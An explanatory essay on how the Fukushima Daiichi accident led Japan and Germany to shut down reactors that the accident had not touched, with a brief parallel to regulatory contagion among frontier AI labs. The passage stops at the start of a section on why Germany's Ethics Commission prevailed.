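# How the Fukushima accident shut down unrelated reactors: regulatory and political contagion in nuclear power and its parallel in AI

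## What failed at Fukushima Daiichi, and how different were the world's other reactors?

The Fukushima Daiichi accident began on 11 March 2011 at a nuclear power station on the north-east coast of Japan, about 260 km from Tokyo. An earthquake and the tsunami that followed left the station without electricity, which stopped the cooling, and the fuel in three of its six reactors melted. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and ran the station. Japan's regulator rated the accident level 7, the top of the international scale for nuclear events, which only Chernobyl had reached before.

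Within fourteen months of the accident, every reactor in Japan was off, Germany had closed eight of its seventeen, and the European Union had ordered safety reviews of reactors of every type. The United States, France and Britain kept theirs running. Many of the reactors that stopped were far from the flooded coast and had a different design from those at Fukushima Daiichi.

A correlated shutdown, in which one event stops many units within a short period, is harder on a country than the loss of one plant. Japan got 29 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. Fifteen years after the accident, it had 15 reactors in operation, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026). AI could face a similar problem. A handful of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most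 capable general-purpose models, do comparable work, and an incident at one could change what governments and the public allow the others to do.

### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods stop the reaction within seconds by absorbing the neutrons that sustain it, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. This decay heat is roughly 6 to 7 per cent of full output at the moment of shutdown, a little over 1 per cent an hour later and about half a per cent after a day. It varies approximately with the time since shutdown to the power −0.2, so a tenfold wait still leaves more than half of it. Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi each generated 784 megawatts of electricity, which takes about three times as much heat. A day after shutdown, each core would still have given off about ten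 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about 14 tonnes of water an hour.

Water therefore has to keep moving through a reactor after it shuts down, and the pumps, valves and gauges for this mostly run on electricity. That power comes from the grid, or from diesel generators if the grid fails. Engineers call the loss of both a station blackout. Only batteries then remain, and they can run valves and instruments but not large pumps.

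All six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were boiling water reactors (BWRs), in which water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly. Units 2 to 6 had a blackout pump that ran on the reactor's own steam and needed only battery power for control. The American Nuclear Society explains that the pump discharged its used steam into a pool inside the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor, so the decay heat ends up in that pool during a blackout. Such a system delays overheating, but the heat stays in the building until something carries it outside. TEPCO attributes the accident to a failure of cooling.

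### From the earthquake to the explosions

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46, 180 km from the plant. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running, while Units 4, 5 and 6 were down for inspection. Sensors detected the shaking and triggered the control rods. The earthquake also wrecked switchgear and power lines, cutting all six units off from the grid. Twelve of the thirteen diesel generators started; the other was under maintenance. In the most detailed technical account of the sequence (IAEA (2015)), the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, judged that the units had responded as designed up to this point. However, horizontal shaking exceeded the design value at three units, according to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (2011) from INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety institute. Instruments showed no broken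 cooling circuit, but nobody had yet made a detailed inspection.

The first wave arrived at 15:27, 4 to 5 m high, and the sea defences stopped it. The next large wave came about ten minutes later and reached 14 or 15 m. TEPCO had designed the plant for a tsunami of 5.5 m according to the IAEA, or 5.7 m according to INPO, and the ground under Units 1 to 4 was 10 m above the sea. The water destroyed the seawater pumps on the shore, which carried waste heat to the ocean and cooled most of the diesel generators. It then entered the turbine buildings, where generators and switchboards stood in the basements. By 15:41 Units 1 to 5 had lost all alternating current, a condition called station blackout. In Units 1, 2 and 4 the flood disabled the battery supply as well, and the operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or pressure in their reactors. They had a procedure for station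 blackout, but it did not cover losing the batteries too.

Unit 1 failed first. Its older cooling system was a pair of isolation condensers, in which steam from the reactor condenses in underwater tubes and the water flows back by gravity. Just before the tsunami, the operators had closed the condensers' valves, as their procedures required, to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. When the power failed, they could neither see the valves' position nor reopen them, and the IAEA dates the loss of cooling from that moment. INPO cites calculations in which the fuel was uncovered as early as three hours after the earthquake. TEPCO estimates that the reactor received no water for about 14 hours.

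Fuel sits in tubes of zirconium alloy, and hot zirconium reacts with steam to give off hydrogen and more heat. The hydrogen leaked into the upper part of the Unit 1 building, where it exploded at 15:36 on 12 March. Crews had finished connecting a temporary power supply six minutes earlier. Debris from the explosion cut their cables and damaged the hoses they had laid for seawater.

In Unit 3, steam-driven pumps kept the core covered for about 35 hours. Early on 13 March the operators shut off the last pump because they feared its turbine would fail and release radioactive steam. They then could not get the pressure low enough for the replacement pump to inject water, and the core went some seven hours without cooling. The Unit 3 building exploded the next morning, which interrupted the seawater supply and ruined a vent line that workers had prepared for Unit 2. Unit 2's own pump failed around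 midday after running for almost three days, and that core melted too. On 15 March the Unit 4 building exploded, although its reactor held no fuel. INPO thinks the hydrogen may have come from Unit 3, which shared a ventilation stack with Unit 4.

The government ordered people within 3 km of the plant to evacuate on the first evening and widened the zone to 20 km a day later. Two operators died in the flooded turbine building of Unit 4. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people along the coast, but as of 2015 the IAEA knew of no deaths attributed to the radioactive releases.

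### The generator at Unit 6

The fuel in Units 5 and 6 stayed intact because one diesel generator, at Unit 6, could still supply power. Ten of the station's thirteen diesel generators were cooled by seawater, so losing the shoreline pumps would have stopped them even if they had stayed dry. The other three, which TEPCO added later at Units 2, 4 and 6, were cooled by air, and the flood does not seem to have damaged any of them directly. But the switchboards for the generators of Units 2 and 4 were in a basement that flooded, so those two could not deliver power. The Unit 6 generator was in a separate building on higher ground, and enough of its switchgear stayed dry.

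TEPCO had also installed power cables between neighbouring units about a decade earlier, joining 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 6. About sixteen and a half hours into the blackout, workers connected Unit 5 to the surviving generator at Unit 6. Units 5 and 6 both reached cold shutdown, with the water below 100°C, on 20 March. No cable connected them to the four units in trouble.

Physical diversity worked here, but air cooling alone was not enough. The air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 depended on basement switchboards, as the water-cooled ones did, while Unit 6 had a different generator in a different place. Units 5 and 6 had also been shut down since January 2011 and August 2010 respectively, so their fuel gave off far less heat, and Unit 5 could go more than sixty hours before cooling water reached its core. The flood was shallower there as well. TEPCO measured less than 1.5 m of water around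 those two units and 1.5 to 5.5 m around the others.

### Which causes belonged to the reactor design

Units 1 to 5 were early BWRs based on General Electric designs, with a compact containment called Mark I. It holds much less gas than the large domes around most pressurized water reactors, so steam and hydrogen raise its pressure quickly. In Unit 1 the pressure reached 0.84 megapascals, above the design maximum of 0.528. The fire engines could not pump water into the core against that pressure. Venting the containment took about 14.5 hours from the site superintendent's order, because the valves needed power or compressed air and radiation kept workers away from them. Overheated containment seals may also have let the hydrogen out. These problems were directly relevant to other plants with Mark I containments.

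The other causes had little to do with reactor type. The sea wall was too low to protect any plant behind it. In October 2010 TEPCO's risk committee had classed tsunamis as a high-impact, low-probability danger, and the company then decided that the new knowledge about them was not firmly established. A pressurized water reactor with its switchboards in the same basement would also have lost power. Its operators could have vented steam from the secondary circuit directly to the air instead of into the containment, but they too would have needed water. Its fuel tubes also contain zirconium.

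Having six units on one site made the accident worse, because each explosion undid work at the neighbouring reactors and staff had to choose which one to attend to. Oversight was also a problem. NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable, Says IAEA Fukushima Report* reports that the IAEA's director general blamed a belief in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable", which operators held and neither regulators nor the government challenged. A committee had called for a stronger and more independent regulator in 2000, after an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. Japan reorganized its regulator at that time and replaced it in 2012.

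Much of this is what nuclear engineers would call a generic lesson, one that applies to many reactors, including those of other designs. People disagree about whether it was reason enough to shut those reactors down.

### The reactors of 2011

The world had 441 power reactors in operation at the end of 2010, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2011). About three-fifths were pressurized water reactors (PWRs), in which the cooling water stays liquid under high pressure and heats a second circuit, where steam forms. Boiling water reactors (BWRs) made up about a fifth. Canada and India relied on reactors that use heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water. Britain's reactors were mostly gas-cooled and used graphite to slow the neutrons. Russia still ran fifteen water-cooled reactors that use graphite, the same family as Chernobyl's, and the only fast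 reactor in operation, which has no material to slow neutrons.

| Country | PWR | BWR | Heavy water | Gas-cooled | Graphite and water | Fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69 | 35 | – | – | – | – | 104 |
| France | 58 | – | – | – | – | – | 58 |
| Japan | 24 | 30 | – | – | – | – | 54 |
| Russia | 16 | – | – | – | 15 | 1 | 32 |
| South Korea | 17 | – | 4 | – | – | – | 21 |
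| India | – | 2 | 17 | – | – | – | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | – | – | 18 | – | – | 19 |
| Canada | – | – | 18 | – | – | – | 18 |
| Germany | 11 | 6 | – | – | – | – | 17 |
| Ukraine | 15 | – | – | – | – | – | 15 |
| Sweden | 3 | 7 | – | – | – | – | 10 |
| World | 269 | 92 | 46 | 18 | 15 | 1 | 441 |

The United States had more BWRs than Japan and kept them running, while Japan's 24 PWRs stopped along with its BWRs. If shutdowns had depended on similarity to the wrecked reactors, nearly the opposite would have happened.

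### Contagion, shared defects and common shocks

Contagion here means that an event at one unit, firm or country changes how others are treated, even though their own condition has not changed. Two other things can also leave many plants idle.

One is a common external shock, which strikes several units at once. The earthquake and tsunami hit five nuclear sites along the coast. At Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant in the prefecture, the wave was about 9 m high by TEPCO's measurement, and the shaking shut down the reactors, all BWRs. They avoided a meltdown, partly because one line to the grid survived. The earthquake explains why they shut down that afternoon, but politics may be needed to explain why they stayed off.

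Reactors can also share a defect because they have the same design, parts or maintenance. In older BWRs, for example, the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel, is prone to cracking. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO replaced the shroud at Unit 3 in 1998 and later at Units 2, 5 and 1. When an owner finds a crack in one shroud and stops the sister units to inspect them, it does so because they may have the same flaw.

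A common shock changes something in the reactors it stops. A shutdown is contagion if nothing in the reactor had changed and the accident had not exposed a flaw it already had. The German plants Neckarwestheim 1 and Unterweser, whose shutdown the IAEA dates to 6 August 2011, were pressurized water reactors that the tsunami had not touched, and nothing in them had changed since the previous winter.

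The test has to apply to what was known on the day of the halt, because inspectors may find a real weakness months after a government has closed a plant for other reasons. The test also does not show that a halt was wrong, since a generic lesson can be a sound reason to inspect an undamaged reactor closely, and inspection sometimes requires shutting it down.

Contagion can spread through regulators, who may order a plant to stop or refuse to let it restart until it meets new rules. It can spread through politics and public trust, when a government closes plants that its own regulator considers safe or when local leaders refuse their consent. It can also spread through finance, since investors may mark down every company that builds or owns reactors, and lenders may set stricter terms for them. A drop in value or a closure is weak evidence of contagion by itself, because electricity markets,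 financing problems, or competition from gas, coal and renewables could have closed a reactor in the same years without a tsunami. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2017) tries to separate the accident's influence on national policy from these other causes.

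## How did Japan come to shut down every reactor?

Japan's 54 reactors shut down without a law or government order closing them. Each one had to stop for a periodic inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident almost none received permission to restart. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan created in 2012, describes plants closing "one by one" in this way until the last stopped in May 2012.

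The inspections normally cause little trouble. The one at Tomari 3, a PWR on the northern island of Hokkaido, was due to take about 71 days. But reactors stop for inspection on a 13-month cycle, so if none restarts, the whole fleet will be shut in little more than a year without anyone ordering a running reactor to stop. By July 2011, only 19 of Japan's 54 reactors were running and another 19 were in periodic inspection, according to World Nuclear News' *Two-step stress tests for Japanese plants*. Most of the rest had stopped because of the March earthquake, an earlier earthquake in 2007 or a request from the prime minister. That month, the journalists Kogure and Kobori warned in *Industry ministry to check reactors cooling systems* that without restarts the whole fleet would shut "like dominos" by May 2012. The last reactor did shut in May 2012, after most of the others had reached their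 scheduled inspections.

### The request to Hamaoka

The government asked only one plant to stop. On 6 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that he had requested the suspension of every reactor at Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's plant on the Pacific coast. He cited an official estimate of an 87 per cent chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 would strike the region within 30 years, and wanted the reactors off until the company had built defences such as a sea wall. When a reporter asked for the legal basis, Kan replied that there was none and that he had "simply made a request", according to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

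Chubu Electric's board agreed, according to the anti-nuclear group CNIC, which welcomed the decision. Units 4 and 5 stopped on 13 and 14 May, and Unit 3 was already under inspection.

Hamaoka is a borderline case of contagion. Nothing at the plant had changed since the winter, and the government had accepted Chubu Electric's long-standing claim that the plant could withstand the expected earthquake. But the hazard was specific to the site, and Fukushima had just shown what a large wave does to a plant with low defences. Chubu Electric later built a 1.6 km wall reaching 22 m above sea level, according to *Nuclear Power in Japan* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. None of the three reactors has run since the shutdown, and in September 2026 the company withdrew its restart application after a scandal over earthquake data.

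### Stress tests and the consent of towns

At first the government wanted reactors elsewhere back in operation. On 18 June 2011 the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, said he supported restarts, and the mayor of Genkai, a town in the south-west, approved the restart of two reactors there. The Japan Times (2011) reported that the mayor withdrew his approval on 7 July, after the government had begun discussing new tests. The governor of the prefecture had also agreed, but Kogure and Kobori found doubts in the nearby city of Karatsu and in two neighbouring prefectures.

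Four days later three ministers, Edano, Kaieda and Hosono (2011), set out the new policy in *Confirmation of the Safety of Nuclear Power Stations in Japan*. They said that the running reactors complied with the law and that those in inspection were in a safe condition under it, but that many people remained doubtful. In response, they planned two stress tests, modelled on the European ones, to review how a plant would cope with events worse than those it was designed for. A reactor in inspection would have to pass the first test before it restarted. The second would cover all plants and help the government decide whether running reactors could continue operating.

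Two identical reactors could therefore be treated differently because of their inspection dates. The ministers had found no fault in the reactors they were holding back, and they gave public doubt as their reason, which makes this a clear case of contagion through public trust. If they had believed that the plants were dangerous, they would presumably have started with the 19 that were running. There were practical reasons to start with reactors that were already off, since those are the easiest to hold back while engineers check them, and the tests did address a lesson of the accident that applied to reactors in general.

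The tests had no legal force either, as Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary and a lawyer, told reporters the next day. He said that no company could run a nuclear plant without the understanding of local leaders, "not because of the law but as a matter of practice" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2011). Asked whether the government might overrule its expert advisers if they rejected a test result, he told the reporter to consider what residents would think.

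Local consent is still a requirement for restart but is not legally binding, according to *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), a table from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group. In practice, the governor of the prefecture and the mayor of the host town each have something close to a veto. Because local consent is a matter of custom, it was also unclear in 2011 how much weight to give the doubts of places like Karatsu.

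### Tomari 3 and Ohi

Tomari 3 went offline on 5 May 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time since 1970. By then operators had finished the first stress test at several plants. World Nuclear News' *Last Japanese reactor in outage* reported that two PWRs at Ohi, in Fukui prefecture on the Sea of Japan, had approval from the regulators and the government but still lacked local approval.

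The government had approved the restart of Ohi 3 and 4 in mid-April 2012 and urged Fukui's governor and Ohi's mayor to agree. One forecast put Japan 12 per cent short of electricity that summer. The two reactors restarted in July and ran until September 2013, when they too were due for inspection. No other reactor had restarted, so Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

### The regulator and the 2013 standards

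Until 2012 the agency that regulated nuclear safety belonged to the ministry that also promoted nuclear power, and a separate safety commission could only advise. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both on 19 September 2012, as an outside organization under the environment ministry. It wrote new standards, which took effect on 8 July 2013.

Many of the rules outlined in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013) respond directly to the accident. Plants must withstand a tsunami larger than the largest on record. Their permanent batteries must last 24 hours instead of 30 minutes. They need three permanent generators instead of two, plus two mobile ones, with fuel for seven days, and no single cause may disable the switchboards. Operators must also prepare for a melted core, which the old rules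 had left to their discretion. Other requirements go beyond Fukushima and cover volcanoes within 160 km, deliberate aircraft crashes and geological faults. Operators may not put important safety buildings on an exposed fault that could have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years.

Most of this applies to any reactor on a Japanese coast, whatever its type. Before the accident, regulators had no legal power to impose new requirements on existing plants. An amendment in June 2012 gave them that power, known as back-fitting.

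Back-fitting affects idle reactors more than running ones. Yamanaka (2019), an NRA commissioner, explains in *Application of back-fitting rules* that the authority sets a deadline for each new requirement so that the rule does not immediately stop plants in operation. But an idle plant that falls short of the 2013 standards does not meet the conditions for restarting. By July 2013 every reactor except Ohi 3 and 4 was idle, so all the others had to comply before they could restart. Industrial Info Resources reported that the NRA found no immediate safety problem at Ohi 3 and 4 and let them run until their September inspections.

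The standards gave the shutdown a legal basis that it had lacked when it began. The NRA expected to need about six months per application, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan nears zero nuclear again*. Its first approval, for two PWRs at Sendai in the far south-west, took 14 months. Sendai 1 restarted in August 2015.

The World Nuclear Association puts the cost of upgrades at $700 million to $1 billion per reactor, regardless of size or age, so owners had little reason to keep small, old ones. Shikoku Electric retired Ikata 1, a 39-year-old PWR, because the work would have cost about ¥170 billion. Besides the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, owners have closed fifteen, eight of them PWRs.

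Courts could also undo a restart. Takahama 3 and 4, in Fukui, had the NRA's approval and had briefly restarted in early 2016 when a court in neighbouring Shiga prefecture ordered them to stop. The court confirmed its order in June and again in July, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Unit 4 did not enter commercial operation until June 2017. In January 2020 the Hiroshima High Court issued an injunction against Ikata 3, which was in inspection at the time (JAIF, 2020). Each order applied to one plant and was sought by people who did not accept the regulator's judgement.

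The NRA itself has stopped plants that missed a deadline. Each reactor must have a separate backup facility for use in a terrorist attack within five years of approval of its main construction plan. Mihama 3 restarted in June 2021 after a decade offline, missed the deadline that October and shut down again until September 2022.

### Restarts by reactor type

Design diversity means using technically different designs so that one flaw does not affect them all. It did not keep any of Japan's reactors running in 2012, because the hold on restarts applied to every type. It may have mattered more afterwards. Excluding the six units at Fukushima Daiichi, Japan had 24 pressurized water reactors (PWRs) and 24 boiling water reactors (BWRs) at the time of the accident. By April 2026, twelve of the PWRs but only three of the BWRs had restarted. The total was still fifteen in July, according to World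 Nuclear Association's *Japan*.

The return dates in the table are when each reactor resumed commercial operation, usually a few weeks after it restarted. The dates of application, approval and return come from JAIF, and I count the review as the time from application to approval.

| Reactors | Type | Return | Years offline | Years in review | Years from approval to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
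| Sendai 1 and 2 | PWR | 2015 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Takahama 3 | PWR | 2016 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ikata 3 | PWR | 2016 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Takahama 4 | PWR | 2017 | 6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Ohi 3 and 4 | PWR | 2018 | 5, after the 2012–13 run | 3.9 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Genkai 3 and 4 | PWR | 2018 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Mihama 3 | PWR | 2021 | 10 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Takahama 1 and 2 | PWR | 2023 | 12–13 | 1.1 | 7.4–7.5 |
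| Onagawa 2 | BWR | 2024 | 14 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Shimane 2 | BWR | 2025 | 13 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | BWR | 2026 | 14 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

All three BWRs spent longer in review than any PWR that has returned. The main technical reason is the BWR's small containment, where pressure can rise so fast in an accident that the operator has to release steam. At Fukushima Daiichi that steam would have gone out unfiltered. In January 2013 the NRA commissioner Toyoshi Fuketa said no BWR would restart without filtered vents, which trap much of the radioactive material. The Japan Times (2013) reported that he expected a substantial number of reactors to need two or three years before they could join the queue for review.

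PWRs got five years' grace for the same equipment, so they applied first. All twelve reactors in the July 2013 applications were PWRs, and the first BWR applications, for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7, came on 27 September. While reviewing those two, the NRA concluded that BWRs also needed a system to circulate and cool water inside the containment, to relieve the pressure without releasing anything. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the NRA had made this system mandatory.

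The vents also became a local political issue. Using one deliberately releases some radioactivity, and agreements between operators and local governments require the prefecture's approval to install it. Because of this design feature, governors had another decision to make, which most PWR owners did not face at the start.

### Location, ground and operator

Reactor type is hard to separate from location and ownership. All twelve PWRs are in the western half of the country, on Kyushu, Shikoku or in Fukui, and belong to three companies that own no BWRs. Most BWRs are further east, closer to the damage and the evacuees. A governor in the west might have found it easier to agree to restart a reactor of any type.

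Shimane 2 is a BWR in western Japan. The tsunami did not reach it, and its owner, Chugoku Electric, had nothing to do with the accident. Its review still took 7.7 years, the longest of the fifteen, so a western location did not guarantee a quick review. Its reactor type may not fully explain the delay, since the NRA also reviews each site's earthquake hazard.

Two PWRs, however, also fared badly in the review. The NRA took twelve years to approve Tomari 3, which now awaits a new 19 m sea wall that Hokkaido Electric expects to complete around March 2027. In November 2024 the NRA rejected Tsuruga 2, in Fukui, after concluding that an active fault might run beneath the plant. Tsuruga 2 is the only reactor to have failed the review outright.

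Reactor type also has little to do with some of the delays after approval. Mihama 3 and Takahama 1 and 2 had the shortest reviews apart from Sendai's, but then took between five and seven and a half years to restart. They date from the 1970s and needed extensive work to run beyond 40 years. Tokai 2, a BWR north-east of Tokyo, was approved in 2018, but in 2023 its owner found gaps around the steel reinforcement of its new sea wall and suspended the work. The owner now expects to finish in December 2026.

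Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 is the best evidence that the operator matters. TEPCO, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, also owns this plant, in Niigata prefecture on the opposite coast. Units 6 and 7 were the first BWRs to pass the review, in December 2017, almost seven years before any BWR restarted. The NRA then banned the plant from operating because of security breaches and did not lift the ban until December 2023. The governor approved a restart in November 2025, although a survey found residents divided, and the prefectural assembly approved it in December. Nuclear Engineering International reported that about 60 per cent of the staff due to operate Units 6 and 7 had never run a reactor.

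TEPCO started Unit 6 on 21 January 2026, stopped it within hours when an alarm sounded, and tried again on 9 February. An electrical leak in the generator delayed commercial operation from March to 16 April, according to Nuclear News' *Japan's TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026).

Unit 7 has the same advanced BWR design as Unit 6 and won approval on the same day, but it remains off. TEPCO missed the October 2025 deadline to finish the unit's anti-terrorism facility and began removing the fuel it had loaded the year before. Unit 6 had a later deadline, and JAIF reported that the NRA has since extended it to April 2031. The extension does not cover plants whose deadline has already passed.

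## Why did Germany close reactors that the accident had not touched?

The German authorities, unlike Japan's, ordered reactors off within a week of the accident, and parliament then closed them by law. Half of the eight reactors that Germany closed in 2011 were pressurized water reactors, a different type from those at Fukushima, and a tsunami like the one in Japan is practically impossible in Germany. But Germany had already decided once to give up nuclear power, and had reversed that decision only three months before the accident.

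### The phase-out of 2002 and the extension of 2010

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder agreed on a phase-out with the power companies in 2000 and made it law in April 2002. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one a remaining allowance of electricity to generate, after which it had to stop. The allowances worked out at an average lifetime of 32 years, according to *After Fukushima*, an overview by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. Owners could move allowances from older plants to newer ones, and the law set no final date. Two small plants, Stade and Obrigheim, closed in 2003 and 2005.

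Angela Merkel's second government, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, kept the goal but called nuclear power a "bridging technology" on the way to renewables. In December 2010 it raised the allowances, adding an average of 12 years per reactor. It also taxed nuclear fuel. The tax brought in €6.285 billion by 2016, according to the Federal Constitutional Court (2017), which struck it down.

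The extension revived the anti-nuclear movement, and a wave of protests was already under way when the earthquake struck, as the sociologists Hoffman and Durlak (2016) describe in *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*.

### The moratorium and the election

On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake, about 60,000 people formed a 27-mile human chain in Baden-Württemberg, in south-west Germany. Activists had planned it well before the accident. Merkel at first set Germany apart from Japan, telling reporters, "We know how safe our plants are."

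On 14 March, after the second explosion at Fukushima Daiichi, Merkel and the premiers of the five states with nuclear plants agreed to review all 17 German reactors and to shut the seven oldest for three months, a suspension known as the moratorium. Merkel said that something impossible "by all scientific benchmarks" had happened in a highly developed country, and that this had consequences for Germany. The federal states supervise nuclear plants, so they issued the shutdown orders. Hesse, for example, ordered the two reactors at Biblis to close on 18 March.

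Baden-Württemberg voted on 27 March. The Christian Democrats had governed the state since 1953, and their premier, Stefan Mappus, had strongly supported the lifetime extension. They remained the largest party but lost power to a coalition of the Greens, who won 24 per cent, and the Social Democrats. Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green premier of a German state.

### Reactors chosen by age

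The moratorium applied to every reactor that had begun operation in or before 1980, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. The official reasons, given in *A new energy era begins* (2012) on Germany's official information portal, were that plants from the 1970s had lower safety standards than later ones and that some of them, the older BWRs, resembled the Fukushima reactors in some respects.

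The table lists the reactors in the order in which they first supplied the grid.

| Reactor | Type | First on the grid | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | PWR | 1974 | 2011 |
| Biblis B | PWR | 1976 | 2011 |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | PWR | 1976 | 2011 |
| Brunsbüttel | BWR | 1976 | 2011 |
| Isar 1 | BWR | 1977 | 2011 |
| Unterweser | PWR | 1978 | 2011 |
| Philippsburg 1 | BWR | 1979 | 2011 |
| Grafenrheinfeld | PWR | 1981 | 2015 |
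| Krümmel | BWR | 1983 | 2011 |
| Gundremmingen B | BWR | 1984 | 2017 |
| Grohnde | PWR | 1984 | 2021 |
| Gundremmingen C | BWR | 1984 | 2021 |
| Philippsburg 2 | PWR | 1984 | 2019 |
| Brokdorf | PWR | 1986 | 2021 |
| Isar 2 | PWR | 1988 | 2023 |
| Emsland | PWR | 1988 | 2023 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | PWR | 1989 | 2023 |

The government closed four of Germany's six BWRs, the reactor type used at Fukushima, and four PWRs. The other two BWRs, at Gundremmingen, ran for years more, so resemblance to Fukushima did not determine which reactors closed. The closed reactors were the country's oldest, except for Krümmel, which was already off because of technical faults and which the government never let restart.

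Age also matters because the 2002 law allowed for an average lifetime of 32 years on the grid, which all seven of the oldest reactors had reached by 2011. The nine reactors that stayed open in 2011 ran for between 33 and 37 years. The accident therefore shortened operation by about 12 years per reactor compared with the December 2010 law, but by rather little compared with the 2002 law. The comparison is only rough, because the allowances were amounts of electricity and a plant with long outages used them up more slowly. In October 2015, five of the eight reactors closed in 2011 still had some allowance left.

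### What the engineers found

On 17 March the environment ministry asked the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK), its independent panel of experts, to review all 17 reactors. The RSK finished the review in two months.

Germany first compared its reactors with Fukushima Daiichi, whose design was inadequate for a tsunami that recurs about once in 1,000 years. German designs allow for earthquakes that recur about once in 10,000 years and floods that recur about once in 100,000, according to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*. The German government's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2012) gives the flood standard as once in 10,000 years, still much rarer than the Fukushima tsunami. Every German plant also had at least one additional secured power supply compared with Fukushima Daiichi, and more emergency generators, at least two of them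 protected against external impacts.

The RSK then looked at how each plant would cope with events beyond its design, such as a stronger earthquake, a station blackout, the loss of cooling water or an aircraft crash. For most of these events it defined three levels of robustness above a basic one. At the top level, the RSK judged it practically impossible that operators would fail to stop the chain reaction, cool the fuel or contain the radioactivity.

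The results did not correlate with either design or age. Owners had fitted older plants with partly independent emergency systems, and some of these plants did very well on particular points. No plant reached the top level on every criterion. For aircraft crashes, the top level meant surviving the impact of a large passenger jet. Even so, the experts saw no urgent need to close any reactor, DW reported. Their 116-page report contained no recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest reactors permanently, according to UBA's *RSK publishes safety review report*.

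The RSK acknowledged that its review was rushed. It had mostly had to postulate its criteria because there was no time to derive them from scientific analysis, and it could not assign the levels with consistent reliability. It also assumed that each plant was in the condition its licence required. The lack of a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the old plants were as safe as the new ones, but the review did not give the government a reason to close the old ones either. When the environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, presented the report, he credited the plants with a "basic robustness" and cited a terrorist attack with aircraft as the exception. That is a serious hazard, but the Fukushima accident provided no new information about it.

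### What the Ethics Commission argued

In early April Merkel's government appointed a second panel, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply. Its two chairs were Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, the president of the German Research Foundation. The other 15 members included a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a trade union leader and Jürgen Hambrecht of the chemical company BASF. None of them represented a company that ran reactors.

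In *Germany's energy transition* (2011), the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply conceded that the accident had not changed the risks of nuclear energy, but wrote that it had changed how people perceived them. The accident had happened in a high-tech country, and for weeks nobody could bring it to an end or put a limit on the damage. It began with a wave higher than the designers had assumed, which showed that safety calculations are only as reliable as their assumptions.

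From there the members disagreed. Some rejected nuclear power categorically. Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the damage by its probability, so a huge but very unlikely accident can count for no more than many small ones. These members thought this formula does not work for reactors, because the probabilities hold only within the assumed design limits and nobody can say how far the damage could spread or how long it could last. They also thought a society cannot plan to learn from reactor disasters the way builders and road engineers learn from accidents. They concluded that nobody has the right to impose such a risk on others.

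Others argued that no source of electricity is free of risk, so a country should compare the probabilities and consequences of each source's risks, and different countries may reasonably reach different answers. They thought the comparison went against nuclear power in Germany, because almost all scientific studies found that renewables and energy efficiency carried lower health and environmental risks.

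The two sides did not settle this, but they agreed that the reactors should close as soon as less risky sources could replace them. The commission thought this would take at most a decade. It recommended that the eight reactors already off, with a total capacity of 8.5 gigawatts, never restart, because the moratorium had shown that Germany could do without them.

The agreement therefore depends on what replaces nuclear power. The commission admitted that its comparison held "to a lesser extent" for fossil fuels, and only if Germany met its climate targets. It also ruled out simply buying nuclear power from neighbouring countries. Its evidence from the moratorium was weak, because Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, about a quarter of the 8.5 gigawatts, had already been idle for years, and a few weeks in spring are a poor test of supply on a winter evening. The commission itself noted that other sources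 would have to cover the peaks in summer and winter.

The ten-year timetable is also hard to reconcile with the categorical view. If nobody may impose the risk on others, it is not obvious why nine reactors could keep running until 2022. The legal scholar Jens Kersten pointed to this ambivalence in *Europe After Fukushima* (2012, with Uekoetter and Vogt), although he considered the phase-out reasonable and constitutional. Members who preferred to compare risks did not have this problem, because for them the timing depended on when the alternatives were ready.

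### Why the Ethics Commission prevailed

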